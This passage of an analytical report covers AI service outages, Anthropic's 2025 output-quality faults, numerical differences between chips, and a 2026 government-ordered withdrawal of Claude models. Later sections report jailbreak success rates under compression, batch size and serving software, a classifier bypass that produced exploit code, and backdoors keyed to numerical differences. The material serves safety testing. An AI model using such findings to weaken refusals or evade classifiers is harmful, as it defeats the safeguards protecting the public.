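1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1) = (1 − p^k) / (1 − p)

If each request gets at most three attempts, a 10 percent failure rate adds only 11 percent to the load, so retries are useful for small faults. At a 50 percent failure rate, each request takes 1.75 attempts on average, and at 90 percent it takes 2.71. Retries can also multiply across layers. If the user's app, a web service and a login service each make up to three attempts, a single request can reach the database 27 times.

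These effects can combine. If the cache hit rate falls from 95 to 80 percent while half of all database requests fail, the database could receive seven times its normal load (4 × 1.75). Losing one of three regions adds only 50 percent to the load on each of the others, so spare capacity sized for that loss is too small for a failed cache and a wave of retries. The formula for retries assumes a fixed failure rate, but retries cause more failures when the database is overloaded.

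### Why an overload can outlast its cause

Suppose a login service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. A fault halves its capacity to 50 for a few minutes, so a queue builds up. Soon every request waits so long that the program that sent it gives up and tries again, making up to three attempts in all. These retries raise the load to 180 requests a second, and almost all the service's work is wasted because it still spends time on the abandoned requests.

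When the fault ends, capacity returns to 100 requests a second, but 180 are still arriving. The queue keeps growing, so every answer comes too late and programs keep retrying. Before the fault, the service ran comfortably with the same machines and number of users. To recover, engineers have to raise capacity above 180, cut original requests to 33 a second or fewer, or stop the retries and clear the queue.

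Bronson and colleagues named this pattern a metastable failure in 2021. A system can run normally for a long time in a vulnerable state until a trigger overloads it. A feedback loop then keeps it overloaded even after the trigger has gone. In 2022, Huang and colleagues studied such failures at many organisations and found that retries were the most common feedback loop.

In the example, the load triples in the worst case, when every request times out and every program uses all its attempts. That exceeds capacity if the service is normally more than a third busy, so a service with three regions could meet the 67 percent limit and still be vulnerable. Real services avoid the worst case by waiting longer between attempts, refusing requests they cannot answer in time (load shedding), or using circuit breakers, software that stops sending requests to a failing system.

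The outage of 20 April 2026 looks like a metastable failure. OpenAI describes the original fault as temporary and says that retries, caching and routing amplified the overload and kept the service from recovering smoothly. Engineers had to reduce traffic, move it to healthier machines and repair the overloaded systems. But OpenAI does not say when the original fault ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overload outlasted it, or by how long.

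On 3 February 2026, retries delayed a rollback, much as the telemetry service had delayed its own repair in 2024. A settings change had introduced an unexpected type of data and broken many logins. Users' apps kept trying to log in, and the extra traffic slowed the system that distributes settings. OpenAI (2026) says engineers switched off the faulty feature at about 1:01 pm and most regions had recovered by 1:03. In one region, the corrected settings arrived late, and recovery took until 3:05. The faulty settings may have remained active there, so this was not a clear case of an overload continuing after its cause was removed.

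### Rollbacks that did not last, and pauses that ended badly

A rollback can be fast when the control plane is healthy. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small group of machines. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18 pm and the service had recovered by about 5:19, according to OpenAI (2026). The outage lasted 40 minutes, nearly all of it before the reversal.

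Eleven days later, an automatic deployment reversed a successful rollback. New routing settings were incompatible with the version of an internal service that OpenAI was running, so the service could not retrieve users' data. Engineers restored the old settings by 2:50 am and tried to block the new ones, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. An automatic deployment then reinstalled the faulty settings, and the errors returned at 4:24. OpenAI (2026) says engineers repeated the rollback, applied the correct block and later fixed the bug. The Next Web counted this as the company's fourth incident in four days in *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

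The service had worked for an hour and a half between the two failures, so a quick check after the rollback would have found nothing wrong. A withdrawn model could return in the same way if an automatic system still has instructions to install it. Engineers who withdraw a model should therefore trigger the next automatic deployment themselves, on a few machines, and check that the model stays off.

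Resuming after a pause can also cause an outage. Earlier in 2026, a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns OpenAI's machines to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information about the machines. When the pause ended on 4 March, the queued changes all ran at once and removed several inference engines from service. OpenAI (2026) reports about 30 minutes of errors and delays, mostly in the API, before engineers finished reassigning machines by hand. An operator who pauses a system to investigate a safety problem would need to discard or recheck the queued changes before restarting it.

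OpenAI (2026) traced a login fault on 19 August 2026 to two incompatible configurations in its login systems. It promised to make rollbacks gradual by default and keep faster methods for emergencies. Gradual rollbacks limit the damage if the old version no longer works with the rest of the system, but they leave the faulty version running for longer. OpenAI does not say who can choose the faster method or under what conditions. That choice would matter most when a model is doing harm, because a gradual rollback would expose more people to the harm.

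### Later outages and repeated promises

ChatGPT and Codex failed for many users again on 3 September 2026. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the phone again. It attributed the outage to a routing error, according to USA Today, cited in International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. International Business Times also reported that in October some users had trouble logging in or loading chats on their phones for more than a day and a half. On 11 November, an outage affected logins and several ChatGPT features for about ten hours, according to a monitoring site cited in International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*. More conversation errors followed on 25 and 30 November and on 1 December. OpenAI had not given a cause for the 1 December errors when International Business Times reported them.

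One monitoring service counted 45 of these incidents in the 90 days to late October, only one of them major, while another counted more than 100 between mid-August and mid-November. Some incidents affected billing pages or usage reports, so the totals do not measure how often people could not use ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised similar fixes after two similar incidents in 2026. On 4 February, a provider took a database replica offline for scheduled maintenance. The remaining replicas became overloaded, retries added more traffic, and ChatGPT had errors for 53 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reported a peak error rate of about 18 percent worldwide. It promised more replicas in critical regions, better automatic routing between regions and better control of retries. On 19 July, the loss of a replica during maintenance overloaded the others, and OpenAI again promised better routing and better control of retries.

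Either the February repairs were unfinished in July, or they did not cover this database, or they were too small for the load. OpenAI does not say whether both outages involved the same database, so the second does not prove that the company had neglected its first promise. It does show that any testing the company had done by July had not ensured that this service could keep running after losing a replica.

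In December 2024 OpenAI planned to test its systems by causing failures deliberately, and in June 2025 it planned regular recovery drills. In July 2026 it promised to test database restarts, the loss of a replica and the loss of a region. These plans show that its engineers understand the problem, but they are weak evidence that the drills took place and weaker evidence that the service passed them. The write-up of the 21 November outage is unusual in describing a completed test, in which engineers sent all queries to the primary database and confirmed their explanation of why it had failed.

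Incident reports are also a biased record of testing. If a drill finds a fault and engineers repair it, the outage it prevents never appears on the status page. OpenAI may have run many successful drills that outsiders don't know about. It could provide evidence of them by publishing the date of each drill, what engineers switched off, how much traffic the service was carrying, how long recovery took and whether the provider's staff had to help.

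The date matters because growth uses up spare capacity. Suppose a service has three regions, each 60 percent busy, and passes a test of losing one. If traffic grows by 3 percent a month and the operator adds no capacity, each region will be more than 67 percent busy after four months, and the service will fail the same test. An operator growing that fast would have to repeat the test every few months or whenever traffic reaches a set level.

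## Anthropic, 2025 and 2026: one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of accelerator: NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI's engineers knew a failover had worked when ChatGPT began answering again, but Anthropic also has to check the quality of the answers, because a healthy machine can respond on time and still give a worse answer than another machine would have. Anthropic says it holds all three platforms to strict equivalence standards so that users get the same quality from each. In August and September 2025, it failed to meet that standard because of three faults in its serving system, the first of which went uncorrected for a month.

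### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Where | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | All platforms, mostly Anthropic's own | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix released 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing words | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

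In the first fault, Anthropic's routing software sent some ordinary, shorter requests to servers being prepared for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and tokens are words or pieces of words. At first the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock it peaked at 0.18 percent. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

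About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. So many users were affected because programmers send a lot of requests. Even if only 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30 percent chance that at least one will be. The actual requests were not independent, because the router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

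The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, was easier to see. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected. It has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

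The third fault took the longest to understand. To produce each token, a model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then keeps only the most probable tokens, typically those that together account for 99 or 99.9 percent of the probability, and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped that token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround.

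The cause was a mix of number formats. The model calculated its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits because that was faster. As a result, two steps could disagree about which token was most probable, and the software could drop that token. In late August 2025 engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which exposed the second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

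This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too. The approximation had been used because the exact method was prohibitively slow. While investigating, the engineers found that this was no longer true, which nobody had checked before, and they switched to the exact method.

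Users had incomplete information at the time. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found and resolved two issues, but it did not mention the corrupted output. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the compiler fault. The routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

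Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, measures performance, has engineers try the model themselves and sends the new version to a small group first. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong word halfway through a calculation may not change the final answer, which is usually all a benchmark scores.

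The evaluations were also too noisy to reliably detect the misrouting. If a model scores 80 percent on a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to the wrong servers and every one of those answers is wrong, the score falls by less than a point. Even if 16 percent are misrouted and one in ten of those answers changes from right to wrong, the score falls by 1.6 points, which is still less than the standard error.

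A benchmark of any size will miss a routing fault if its questions go straight to a correctly configured server instead of following the route users' requests take. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which suggests that its earlier evaluations did not fully cover that route.

Users noticed the faults before they showed up in evaluations, but their reports were hard to interpret. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing, because they had no reason to think load balancing affected the quality of answers.

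### A mismatch in January and a move in March

Load balancing caused problems again on 12 and 13 January 2026. Some of the servers for Claude Opus 4.5 were configured differently, so the load balancer spread traffic unevenly and overloaded part of the system. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports about two hours of errors and degraded service over two incidents. As in the routing fault of 2025, the servers were not as interchangeable as the load balancer required. But overloaded servers return errors, which monitoring can count, so engineers corrected this mismatch in hours instead of weeks.

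On 26 and 27 March a slow internal network at Anthropic disrupted communication between parts of the serving system. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 returned errors until engineers moved the affected work to healthy infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), Sonnet had recovered by 12:00 UTC, about five hours after the first public notice. The error rate for Opus was back to normal at 13:40, and Anthropic declared the incident over at 16:30.

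This migration restored service. The destination must have had enough spare capacity, which OpenAI's regions sometimes lacked, and the model must have been able to run there without the faulty network. Anthropic does not say whether the work stayed there, whether the new machines had the same kind of chip, or whether anyone compared the model's answers before and after the move. A near-zero error rate would not show that the answers were unchanged, because the rate would also have been near zero during most of the faults of August 2025.

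### How a change of chip can change a number

A computer stores most fractions only approximately. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Anthropic uses for Claude's probabilities, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 8 and 16, this means that neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart, and anything in between has to be rounded. Suppose a model gives one token a score of 10.04 and another 10.05:

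10.04 / 0.0625 = 160.64, which rounds to 161

10.05 / 0.0625 = 160.80, which also rounds to 161

161 × 0.0625 = 10.0625

Both scores become 10.0625, so their order is lost. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so its numbers in this range are only about 0.000001 apart and 10.05 remains the higher score. If one step of a program uses 32 bits and another uses 16, the first ranks 10.05 higher while the second treats the two scores as equal. The steps on Anthropic's TPUs could disagree in this way.

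Programs break ties between tokens differently. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) that PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, picks the tied token with the lowest number in the model's vocabulary. LMDeploy, a program for serving models, compares many tokens in parallel and picks one of the tied tokens arbitrarily.

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives about 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. In 32 bits, both orders give the same result. A model adds up thousands of numbers for every score, and chips with different designs divide those additions differently.

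Even on one chip, the order of addition can change with the number of other users. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that GPU software divides a sum partly according to batch size, to keep the whole chip in use. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight, although no content from other people's requests enters it.

These differences are usually tiny. If two tokens score 10.04 and 10.05, the second is about 1.01 times (e^0.01) as likely as the first. Losing that difference hardly matters if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but it does matter at temperature zero, where the software always picks the top token, or if a fault removes the top token.

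### From one word to a different answer

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

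Both continuations are reasonable, but the model calculates each new token from all the text before it, including its own earlier words. Once one answer contains "Queens", its scores for the next token can differ from those in the other answer by far more than a rounding error. Any of these larger differences can change another word, making the answers still more different. When Thinking Machines replaced the GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26, though the company had made little effort to speed them up.

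Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at one such fork. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The gap in the first run may have been a single rounding step. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.133, which is e^0.125, and neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

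They tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The least stable was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps. In bfloat16, its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems in a competition of only 30. In 32 bits, its accuracy did not vary. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point. Over 90 percent of the answers to those problems differed at some point between set-ups, so most of the changed words evidently did not affect whether the answer was right.

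### Whether safety tests carry over

Before releasing a model, a company tests how often the model refuses harmful requests. If it runs those tests on GPUs and then serves the model on TPUs, the results carry over only if rounding differences between the chips rarely turn a refusal into compliance. A refusal often depends on the first few words of the reply, so a small change there could matter more than a later one.

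The closest study to a direct test compared different serving software and, separately, different GPUs. Pape and colleagues ran five open models with six serving programs, keeping the weights, prompts and chip the same. The DeepSeek model scored between 61.9 and 78.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the program. Its rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the jailbreaks consistently with every program.

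When the researchers repeated the mathematics test on another type of NVIDIA GPU, none of the DeepSeek model's scores moved by more than 0.7 points. In this experiment, changing the chip affected scores far less than changing the software. Much of the software effect came from default settings that the researchers had to track down. One program, Ollama, penalised repeated words by default, and switching off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. Two programs added an extra marker at the start of the prompt. Moving from GPUs to TPUs or Trainium also changes the compiler and much of the other software, so the small difference between two NVIDIA GPUs is weak evidence that scores would stay as stable after such a move.

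Batch size has a measurable but very small effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring found a change in 0.51 percent of the safety results, but a check by hand confirmed only 17 of 63 suspected changes, giving a corrected rate of about 0.16 percent. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed again with the standard software and none changed with routines whose results don't depend on batch size. This is good evidence that batch size caused the changes, but one person did the checking, and the models were far smaller than Claude.

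Compression can have a much larger effect. A company may store a model's numbers in fewer bits to fit it on a new chip with less memory. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0 percent of the requests, and the 4-bit copy for 24.2 percent. In a test of 400 jailbreaks, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent before compression and 34.8 percent after. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

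Kaya's second method of making 4-bit copies did not significantly change either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. The number of bits therefore does not predict the effect on refusals, and each compressed copy needs its own test. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found similarly uneven results, with two of its five models becoming substantially worse at refusing harmful medical requests in 4 bits. One of these, Meditron-7B, went from refusing 10.2 percent of them to 7.3 percent. But the five models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent before compression, so the choice of model mattered much more than compression.

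An operator can also compress the KV cache, the model's working record of a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful prompts. The fourth column below shows the share of each model's refusals with an uncompressed cache that became answers with a 4-bit cache.

| Model | Refusals, uncompressed | Refusals, 4 bits | Refusals lost at 4 bits | Refusals, 2 bits |
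|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 18.4% |

At 4 bits, the total number of refusals can hide changes on individual prompts. Of the 320 prompts, Mixtral answered 19 after compression that it had previously refused, and refused 22 that it had previously answered, so its total refusals rose only from 120 to 123. Whether this is a safety problem depends on which 19 prompts it now answers. If they include the most dangerous requests, the apparent improvement is misleading.

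None of these experiments compared a model's refusals on NVIDIA's chips with its refusals on Google's or Amazon's. If a model passes a safety test on one platform, that is reasonable evidence that it would pass on another with the same number formats and settings, since rounding alone seems to change few refusals. If the compression or the serving software also changes, the company should repeat the test. Anthropic's faults in 2025 are a reason to repeat it even when the settings are supposed to match.

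### What to compare before a migration

The most useful way to compare the old and new platforms is to send both the same prompts and examine each pair of answers. This comparison needs several measurements, because a fault can leave most of them unchanged.

| Measurement | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Probability of every token in a fixed text | Wrong arithmetic, damaged weights, hidden changes to the prompt |
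| Whether the software chose the most probable token at temperature zero | A fault in selection, like Anthropic's compiler bug |
| Unexpected characters and unusual answer lengths | Corrupted output, unwanted default settings |
| Refusals of harmful requests, and of harmless ones that resemble them | A shift towards compliance or excessive refusal |
| The safety classifier's scores near its threshold | Requests that only one platform would block |
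| All of these through the live router, at live batch sizes | Misrouting, and faults that appear only under load |

In the first row, both platforms calculate probabilities for the same fixed text, so one early difference does not make the rest impossible to compare. This measurement alone would have missed Anthropic's compiler bug if the scores were correct and only the selection was wrong. The check on selection needs only the scores and the chosen token, so software could run it on live traffic without an engineer reading anyone's conversation.

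The company should also compare the old platform with itself, because engineers might otherwise blame the new chip for changes that also happen on the old one. In Kaya's experiment, an 8-bit copy with almost exactly the same probabilities as the original still changed the result for 3 to 10 percent of prompts, depending on the model, though the overall rate did not change significantly.

What matters for the overall rate is whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. If b prompts change from refusal to compliance, c change the other way, and the test has N prompts in all, then:

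shift = (b − c) / N

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found b = 68 and c = 33 among 562 prompts (counting harmful content as compliance). The shift is 6.2 points with a standard error of about 1.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller shifts takes many more prompts. If 10 percent of prompts change one way or the other, a company needs about 7,800 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point shift.

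Rare failures are even harder to detect. At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16 percent, a test of 1,000 prompts has a one in five chance of finding no change. If 3,000 prompts produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million such requests daily.

Even a very large test would miss some faults. Anthropic's compiler bug could change when engineers switched on debugging tools, so the extra logging in a test might hide the fault it was meant to find. Comparing platforms also reveals only differences, so a test would miss a bug that both platforms share, and a bug only on the old platform would make the correct new one look faulty. An attacker may also have planted the difference. Pape and colleagues cite research on backdoors that exploit numerical differences between platforms, and a test could miss a backdoor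 that also needs a secret phrase to activate it.

A test before the move also cannot cover later changes. The load-balancing change that made Anthropic's routing fault much worse came 24 days after the fault began, and tests of the servers in between would have shown at most a very small effect. The comparison therefore has to continue after the migration, at least whenever engineers change the router, the compiler or the batch size. It also has to begin well before an emergency, because a sudden order to stop using a model, such as the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, may leave little time to test its replacement.

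## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: a model withdrawn by government order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and by the end of that evening Anthropic had disabled both for everyone. The serving system had not failed, but the order exposed dependencies that no drain or power cut would have tested, starting with how little Anthropic knew about its users' nationality.

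Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers that block most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic first supplied it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
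| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | The directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed the first letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the second. Executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to New York Times reporting relayed in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic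 Workers Confused*.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The first letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

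The administration later said, according to Axios, that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He named CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

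Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every other model it tried, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration. It objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for a recall, because no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. An open letter with 126 signatures, mostly from people in the security industry, made a similar technical argument, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

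The technical objection is strong because anyone with access to the other models can check it, and Kessler described no finding that contradicts it. But it covers only what the bypass had produced so far. The classifiers keep Fable 5's users from using the full abilities of Mythos 5, so a method that gets past them for a harmless task might work for a harmful one. Anthropic had also disclosed in its launch announcement that Britain's AI Security Institute, in a brief test, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. The statement of 12 June mentions only that no tester had found one.

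A government that suspected something worse had reason to act before it was sure, because it could not take back answers a foreign intelligence service had already received. It could also have asked Anthropic to pause the models voluntarily. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether the government had done so.

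Lawyers also doubted that the department had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to access to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of a hosted model receives answers but never sees its weights or code, so it is unclear whether the company has exported the technology. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June.

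### Why an order about foreigners stopped the model for everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose to shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". To exempt some users from a shutdown, a provider needs a record of who they are, which an ordinary chat service has little reason to keep.

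Internet addresses would not have been enough to identify the users covered by the order, because they show only roughly where people are and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Even a passport might not have been enough, because the export rules don't count lawful residents as foreign nationals, according to Harvard Law Review. Anthropic would have had to check some people's immigration status.

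Identifying users is even harder when a company's software calls Claude through the API, because Anthropic can identify the company's account but not necessarily the person who typed the question. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a customer guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that the rules could reach internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model. Some of these programs run overnight with no user present.

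A selective shutdown would therefore need several things in place before the order arrived:

1. A verified record of each user's status.
2. A login system that applies the record to every session, including those already open.
3. A way for business customers to vouch for their own users.
4. A rule for people whose status is unknown.

Anthropic had to rely on the last of these alone. It failed closed, treating everyone as someone who might be barred.

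Even a good check would have left some risk. If a model had 100 million foreign users and the check wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of them, 100,000 people would still have access, and the company could face penalties. The check would also add a dependency to the login path, so a fault in the identity database could lock out people entitled to use the model. And the company would have to store sensitive documents about all its users in case the government issued such an order.

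The letter of 26 June was much easier to comply with. It listed approved organisations and allowed their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, so Anthropic could restore access from a list of customer accounts without checking anyone's nationality. A regulator can make a partial shutdown practical by basing it on a category that the operator already records. Anthropic has continued to supply later Mythos models to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This makes a future order about particular organisations easier to carry out, but an order about nationality would raise the same problem.

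### Anthropic's own foreign employees

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to run or repair the models. The clearest cases are employees who work directly with the weights because, according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules, even if access to a chat window is not.

Neither Anthropic's statements nor the New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV describes a repair that failed or was delayed because a foreign engineer could not take part. NDTV does describe confusion among the staff, who heard several different explanations for the order, and quotes one asking colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

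The full shutdown may have hidden this dependency, because a model that is off for everyone needs few emergency repairs. If Anthropic had kept it running for Americans, engineers on call would have needed permission to work on it, and the only person who understood a particular chip's compiler might not have been American. During the suspension, Anthropic trained and tested a new safety classifier. It has not said whether the restrictions affected who could do that work.

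The second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, these employees could apparently use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

A company could rehearse for such an order without stopping anything. Google already bars certain experts from helping in its disaster exercises. An AI company could bar everyone who would need a licence, then ask the remaining engineers to restart a model or roll back a classifier on a test cluster.

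### What security teams and other customers lost

Project Glasswing's members had been able to use Mythos 5 for only three days. Before that they had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to the earlier model or somewhat stronger in most cases, and less than half the price.

The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so members may have been able to return to the preview. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that some American members kept access to it. But the article also says the shutdown stripped companies of "raw Mythos AI access overnight", and it gives no source for either claim.

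If the preview stayed on, members mainly lost a lower price and perhaps some capability. If it did not, about 200 organisations lost a tool that, by Anthropic's count, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May.

There is little evidence that the suspension harmed defenders. Axios writes that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, but names no country or failed operation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, William Wright, who runs a security company, predicts a "huge logistical problem" for Anthropic and its partners. By October, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), so the programme recovered. The total does not show how many flaws stayed unfixed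 for longer because of the suspension, or whether attackers exploited any of them.

It is also unclear when foreign members regained access to Mythos 5. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored it to a set of American organisations and was still discussing the others with the government. According to a note added the next day, access to both models was restored, but the note does not list which members had it.

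The effects on ordinary subscribers are better documented, because they follow from Anthropic's terms. At launch, the company included Fable 5 in most subscriptions at no extra cost for 14 days, until 22 June, but the suspension removed the last ten. When the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. On 30 June, customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no return date, only a promise to restore access as quickly as possible.

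The restored service was also slightly worse for some legitimate work. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Customers who tested Fable 5 in its first three days could not assume that their results still held in July.

Some customers may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, because software can request a model by an alias, a name that points to whichever version is newest. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for aliases, routing rules and suppliers that might still send requests to a suspended model. Twitter needed a similar search for references to Sacramento, but here some of the references are in other companies' products. The advice is not evidence that any customer's system broke. Few companies can have come to rely on the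 model within three days, but an order a year after release could have done far more damage.

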